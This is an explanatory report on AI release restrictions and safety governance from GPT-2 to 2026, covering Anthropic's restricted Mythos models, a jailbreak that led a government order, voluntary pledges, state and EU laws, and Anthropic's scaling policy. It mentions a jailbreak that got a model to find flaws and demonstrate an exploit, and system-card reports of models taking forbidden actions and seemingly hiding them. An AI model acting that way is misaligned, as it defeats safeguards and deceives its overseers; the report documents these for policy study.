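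Another independent researcher, Connor Leahy, had announced that he would publish a replica in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. But persuading one replicator is not enough, because withholding a model fails as soon as any other replicator publishes.

OpenAI took nearly nine months to release the full GPT-2 model, but the effective delay was about six. When it released the model in November, it acknowledged that others had released larger ones since August. It had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) illustrates how the press received the full release.

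In those last two months or so, however, anyone could download the Brown replica, and OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that a model of GPT-2's size was not very dangerous in ordinary hands, so the delay probably prevented little harm. It would have been hard to know this in February.

Several developers initially followed OpenAI's example. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and gave some researchers early access. Hugging Face, which hosts and develops models, kept some of its own models private. The start-up AI21 released only a version about as large as the GPT-2 models already public. But the field did not agree on a firm norm that year, according to CSET.

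*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that closed or limited access became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, where it could monitor users and cut them off. Stability AI tried to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, but somebody leaked the model 12 days after the first stage. Keeping a model on company servers also lets the company charge for every use and hide its methods from competitors, so the trend is weak evidence that companies had become more cautious.

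### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available, largely because of its ability to break into software. Attackers need to find a vulnerability (a flaw in a program) and then write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

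Carlini and colleagues asked models to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed in its next version. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a working exploit by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed that the model's skill at writing exploits was one of the main reasons for restricting it.

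Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, though Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically to do so. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. A company that wants a better programming assistant will therefore probably get a better hacking tool too, and must then decide who may use which capabilities.

At the time of the announcement, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched. An attacker with the model could have searched for the same flaws while the software's owners were still fixing them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start by giving them access to the model. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical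 software also got access. The terms of access allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

The Glasswing partners had a better use for a delay than OpenAI had found in 2019, when it mostly gained time for study and discussion. They had specific flaws to find and fix, and each repair would still protect people after the restriction ended.

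As with GPT-2, there were suspicions of hype. The Decoder asked in April whether Mythos was really too dangerous to release. This time outsiders could test at least part of the claim. The UK's AI Security Institute tried the model on simulated attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a step up over previous frontier models, with significant improvement on multi-step attacks. The research organisation Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. These results confirm that the capability was real, though they can't show how much damage a general release would have done.

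### Nine weeks, and what they cost

Anthropic released a model of this class to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. It released one underlying model under two names. The vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, while everyone else got Claude Fable 5, with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. When the classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

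Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. More people could therefore speed up some of the safety work on Mythos, which helps explain the short wait. The wait may have been too short for some software owners. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, so some flaws from the spring may still have been unfixed in June.

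Rivals did not make the restriction pointless during those nine weeks. By June the public could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and government and corporate partners. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 outscored competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark at launch.

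Anthropic gave up about nine weeks of general sales of its best model without falling behind its rivals. The cost was real but manageable, partly because Anthropic could still sell its weaker models, which it improved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 in the meantime. If a rival had started selling an equally capable model in May, each further week of waiting would have lost Anthropic customers and done less to protect the public.

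### The government's order of 12 June

Fable 5 was available for three days before Anthropic withdrew it in response to a US government order. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving either model to any foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic received the order by letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off American customers, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off all users. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script to detect when his access ended, which was at 9:59 that evening.

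The public knows the government's reasons mainly through Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and in one case to demonstrate an exploit.

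Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed nothing unique to Mythos. It said that if the government applied this standard to everyone, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

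Some observers saw the export ban as a punishment. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted to rule out their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the ban was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme concern about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the ban by advertising how dangerous its model was. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," wrote Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher. If a frank warning about a model can lead to an export ban, companies have a reason to keep their warnings vague.

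On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

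In April, Anthropic chose users by what they would do with the model, and it withheld the model from people who had never had it. The government's order in June restricted access by nationality and took away a product that, by Anthropic's account, had already reached hundreds of millions of people. It also stopped work by the defenders whom Project Glasswing was supposed to help. The first American organisations among them to regain access did so after two weeks.

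One clear advantage of an imposed restriction is that it doesn't depend on the company's judgement of its own product. Anthropic decided that Mythos was too dangerous to sell and that Fable was safe enough, and it profited from the second decision. An outside authority that can stop a release within hours is a useful check if it has a sound basis for acting, but in June the government gave Anthropic little to examine or answer. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

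### Release and development

Ball speculated that people worried about extinction, perhaps including some at Anthropic, might welcome the June order because it could slow AI development. The order set no limit on training, but it could have slowed development indirectly by frightening investors or by keeping foreign researchers at Anthropic away from the company's best model.

Anthropic's own restriction did not slow development either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Mythos Preview, says that staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement and fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5. Anthropic delayed internal use only for a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. Anthropic did not base its decision to withhold Mythos Preview on the danger thresholds in its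 safety framework, and it kept developing the model's successors throughout. Slowing development would have meant postponing a training run, which Anthropic did only later in 2026.

Holding back a model protects outsiders from misuse until somebody else builds an equivalent model, but it doesn't stop the model from behaving badly inside the company. The system card reports rare cases in which Anthropic's models took actions they knew or should have known were off limits, and even rarer ones in which they seemed to hide what they had done. It also says that Anthropic found problems in its safety processes only after using Mythos Preview internally.

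The more a model speeds up AI research, the greater the research advantage a company gains by withholding it. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of its threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, and attributed the model's unusually large gains to other causes. It was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. The fifteen-week gap may therefore have given Anthropic only a modest research advantage. With a model that crosses the threshold, a company would make thirty weeks of progress at the old rate in the same fifteen weeks, while everyone else worked with the previous generation.

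Anthropic has since made selective access permanent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that security teams and life scientists can apply to use through verification programmes. The public gets the same underlying model with safeguards, as Fable 5.2. The difference is small for most work: on one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Because this arrangement withholds only a few dangerous skills, the gap between ordinary and vetted users is much smaller than it was under the April restriction.

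The gap between released and unreleased models is harder to see. Outsiders could learn about Mythos Preview in April because Anthropic published a system card for it, the first time it had done so for a model it wasn't selling generally. If Anthropic had kept the model secret, its researchers could have used it in the same way, but outside defenders would have had no head start and AISI couldn't have tested it.

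## Publishing a safety framework: from pledge to law, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, no American or European law required AI companies to explain how they tested frontier models for severe risks, so publishing anything like the Mythos system card was voluntary. By December 2026, such laws were in force in the European Union and California, and New York and Illinois had enacted laws that would take effect at the start of 2027. Few of the industry's other safety norms have become law. Publishing a safety framework is a small burden for a company, which probably helped, since most bills that would have imposed larger burdens failed.

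### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would protect their model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

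The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. None of the eight promises in either version limited how fast a company could train its next model.

The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. Paul Scharre called them a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a collection of reactions from the think tank CNAS.

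In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members can share information about risks through the forum, which also publishes technical reports on how to put a safety framework into practice.

### The Seoul clause

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were more demanding than the previous round of promises. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and South Korean governments, lists most of the big American developers, as well as xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The total later rose to 20, according to *Toward a Federal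 Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced, and explain how the company would stay below them. The law firm Freshfields summarizes these terms in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. In the most extreme circumstances, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, welcomed this promise.

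The word "develop" meant that this clause could stop a training run, which nothing in the White House commitments could have done. But each company would choose its own thresholds, test its own models and decide whether its safeguards were good enough. Nobody could penalise a company for getting these judgements wrong, or for moving a threshold once a model came close to it.

### How many kept their word

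In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with a published policy of this kind. Ten were original Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. Six of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, were not on METR's list. xAI had published only a draft, which it replaced with a finished version in August.

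The first big dispute over a missing document came a few weeks later. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, which reports a model's test results and limitations, until 16 April. Critics said the card lacked detail, and Google published a fuller one later that month. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. In August, Time reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

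The White House commitments had asked for a report on every significant new public release without defining what counted as one, so Google could argue that an experimental version didn't qualify. That argument is weak when anyone can use the model, because calling it experimental doesn't change the risks to the public.

For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

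The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies scoring zero. (One passage in the paper gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government, or that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list.

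A zero in this study means that the company had published no adequate evidence, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it kept the details private to guard against theft. Some high scores also mean little. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, largely because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically.

The study also can't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but the members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to test models and write reports. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories scored well because the commitments suited the way they already worked.

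Outside testing, one weak spot, has since improved. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let a federal testing centre evaluate their models before release.

The newest broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in three of the domains. "Existential safety" refers to a company's preparations for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

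| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D− | F |

These grades are expert opinions, and some panelists campaign for regulation, so a more lenient panel might have given every company a better grade. The ranking is easier to trust because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the top three places in the study by Wang and colleagues, though in a different order.

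Every company in the table scored higher on information sharing than on existential safety. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked measurable thresholds or a truly independent audit, or left it unclear who could stop a release. Two of the original Seoul signatories, Z.ai and last-placed Mistral, had still not published a full framework more than a year after the deadline.

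The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model neared a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Companies were publishing more about their safety work but withdrawing the promises most likely to slow them down.

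### The laws that failed and the laws that passed

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required much more than publication. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Much of the industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

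The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. CSIS notes that none of the newer state bills revived the shutdown requirement.

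New York's RAISE Act shrank similarly. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, legislators had agreed to replace much of it with text close to California's. As the bill changed, it lost its whistleblower protections and a requirement for outside evaluation.

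The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, provides the details and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply.

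OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. The act still binds both companies, but they must demonstrate compliance in another way.

| | EU act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
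|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Covers | Models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the EU | Developers with revenue of at least $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Large frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
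| Outside assessment | Required by the code, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Same as California | Annual audit from 2028 |

Outsiders cannot easily tell which models fall under the American thresholds. Epoch AI's public estimates in May 2026 put only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded that in practice the California and New York rules would cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, and California also counts what they use after pre-training. The revenue test spares start-ups the paperwork, but it also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

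The penalties differ far more than the duties do. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic if its third-quarter revenue continued for a year. If waiting several months costs a company billions, only the European fine is close to large enough to change its decision about whether to wait.

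Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own published framework breaks the law, whereas in 2024 it would only have embarrassed itself. But the company still writes the framework, and it can weaken it later as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A precise promise also exposes a company to fines that a vague one doesn't, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague ones. Audits alone don't remove that problem, because an auditor checking compliance with a vague framework can't hold the company to a stricter standard.

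The European code comes closest to keeping the Seoul clause. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The developer makes the first judgement, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but the act now lets the European Commission overrule it by restricting the model or ordering its withdrawal.

### Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier AI law. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

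In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls the draft's requirements for frontier models the most important part for many developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

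The two sponsors then revised it into the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. The new version would override fewer state laws and has stronger auditing provisions. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on verifying and evaluating AI, had criticised the first draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the revision the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

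Senators went further in September, after a summer of alarming incidents. They negotiated over a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. It would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

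Neither effort produced a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. On 29 September, the day the company heads signed their accord at the White House, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

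Democrats won both chambers in November and plan many AI bills for January 2027 (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is running to lead the Senate Democrats, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado complained in a letter that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked it to consider banning recursive self-improvement (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Such a ban would restrict how companies develop AI, which none of the American laws so far does. On 4 December, the Associated Press confirmed that the party still intended to act (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms*, 2026).

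Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Any federal law before 2029 will therefore probably need Republican votes and Trump's signature.

### Whether any model waited

Frontier developers have held models back since 2023, but none of these pledges or laws was clearly the cause. Anthropic's framework did not prompt the restriction of Mythos Preview, the government used export controls against Fable 5, and OpenAI halted training after its agents' break-ins. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the model's paperwork was ready.

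OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex also stayed on sale despite an early dispute under SB 53. In February 2026, Fortune reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with such strong hacking capabilities. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the two sides disagreed about what the framework meant. It is some progress that this is now a legal question, when before 2026 it would have been an argument about the company's sincerity, but the ambiguity helped OpenAI, which had written the framework.

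Shorter delays could easily have gone unnoticed. Outside testing and writing a launch report take time, but companies don't publish the date they would otherwise have released a model. Europeans have waited longer than Americans for some AI products from Apple and Meta, but those companies mostly blamed privacy and competition law.

Supporters of transparency can reply that a first step shouldn't be judged by whether it causes delay, because legislators can't write sensible limits without knowing what companies test for or how often safeguards fail. The expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto treated transparency as a condition for better research on frontier safety. In 2025, Anthropic proposed a disclosure law for the largest developers. Publication has also made it possible to catch companies backing away from their commitments. Because earlier versions were public, the Future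 of Life Institute could show that four developers had weakened their pause pledges.

Critics answer that a company can disclose everything and still race to build more capable systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who served on the index's panel, said that companies had become less willing to hold back new systems until they had adequate safeguards, and that "the capabilities race has become more extreme". The panel made a similar complaint about technical methods for spotting bad behaviour in models: "detection is not prevention". On this view, a disclosure law can do harm if legislators treat it as sufficient.

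The critics are right about pace so far. The supporters are right that any limit on pace would need reliable information about what companies are doing, but that argument gets weaker each year that limits don't follow disclosure. What companies have to disclose also matters. In the Stag Hunt, a company slows down once it has good reason to expect that its rivals will too. Rivals can learn from a safety framework which dangers a company tests for, but usually not when its next training run starts, how much larger that run will be, or how many weeks the company would really wait after a bad result.

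## Promising to stop at a danger threshold: Anthropic's policy and its rivals

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI feared that a race in the last stage of building AGI would leave no time for safety work. The company left the terms to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

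OpenAI has never announced that any project met this condition. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. That November, OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic after dismissing Altman, but the talks came out of a leadership crisis, not a finding that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

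Some people think Anthropic now fits the description in OpenAI's charter. FeedBagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay that makes this argument and calls on OpenAI to surrender the AGI race. But the clause applies only if the other project gets close to AGI "before we do". OpenAI decides whether that has happened, and a company near the front can nearly always believe it is ahead.

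In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omitted the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported, though the Charter stayed online. That month Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and he proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. Someone who believes this has little reason to help a single rival build AGI first, even a careful one.

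### One threshold, step by step

Most later promises have depended on what a company's own models can do, taking the form "if a model can do X, we will not proceed without safeguard Y". People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can agree to such a promise, because it requires little of the company until a model can do X. The hard part is finding out whether a model can do X, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, shows how the company does this for biological and chemical weapons.

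Anthropic has two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few specialists in the world who know how.

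The testers used a helpful-only version for much of this work, because a model that refuses a question looks less capable than it is. For CB-1 they relied partly on automated tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On a test of practical virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. On a test of designing DNA that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order, it succeeded for only one virus out of ten. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the scores reflect what would work in a laboratory.

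The CB-2 assessment relied more on human judgment. Specialists developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2, and none of Anthropic's experts has yet given any model a 4. In another exercise, biologists worked in pairs with people skilled in using language models and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. The task was harmless but needed some of the same skills. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of the nine participants thought they could not have done it without the model.

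These results alone don't settle whether the model crosses either threshold. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-1, and treated it as if it does. It decided that the model doesn't cross CB-2, because the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic therefore treated doubt as a reason to assume the model crosses the lower threshold, but not the higher one. This may be partly because it had already built the CB-1 safeguards, so it could assume the worst without doing anything new.

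Those safeguards include classifiers, checks on anyone who asks for an exemption, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also restricted some biology research that has both peaceful and dangerous uses, even though it had judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It concluded that the remaining risk was low but "not negligible", and released the model.

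In this case the safeguards made Anthropic's model somewhat less useful rather than delaying it. The company's classifiers had blocked so much harmless biology that in August it cut the number of blocks on Fable 5 by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Virologists and toxicologists remained largely shut out.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

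Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a level of capability with the safeguards it required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstrips the necessary safety procedures. The promise applied regardless of what Anthropic's rivals did. The Seoul commitments borrowed much of this structure in 2024.

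The second version, of October 2024, kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" but loosened the procedures. Anthropic had six months between full assessments instead of three, and it no longer had to show a sixfold margin of scaling between its tests and a threshold, because it could not make such predictions with confidence. Anthropic keeps a public list of where it fell short in the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. These lapses are small, and few other companies have published anything comparable.

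The policy had its first real test in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Because it had them ready in time, it didn't need to pause, which is how a conditional promise should work if a company plans ahead.

Eight days before the launch, however, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, while the amended one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned, plausibly, that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than by having an employee steal the model. But outsiders can't put much trust in a security standard that a company may relax a week before having to meet it.

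After Opus 4, the judgements became harder. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz called keeping that model at ASL-3 in November 2025 "a non-trivial decision". The following February, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and "more subjective than we would like". It still published a sabotage risk report for the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the release but said the process "is breaking down". Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the policy.

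### Version 3 and its critics

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Its main reason is the collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also had a technical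 reason, having found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for capabilities nobody had seen yet. The new policy therefore asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe and lets developers decide how to make it.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised that it would publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, and would grade itself against those goals. It calls the goals "not hard commitments". The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model above the AI research threshold and Anthropic has withheld important parts of the report from the public.

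Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He also relayed the awkward question, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

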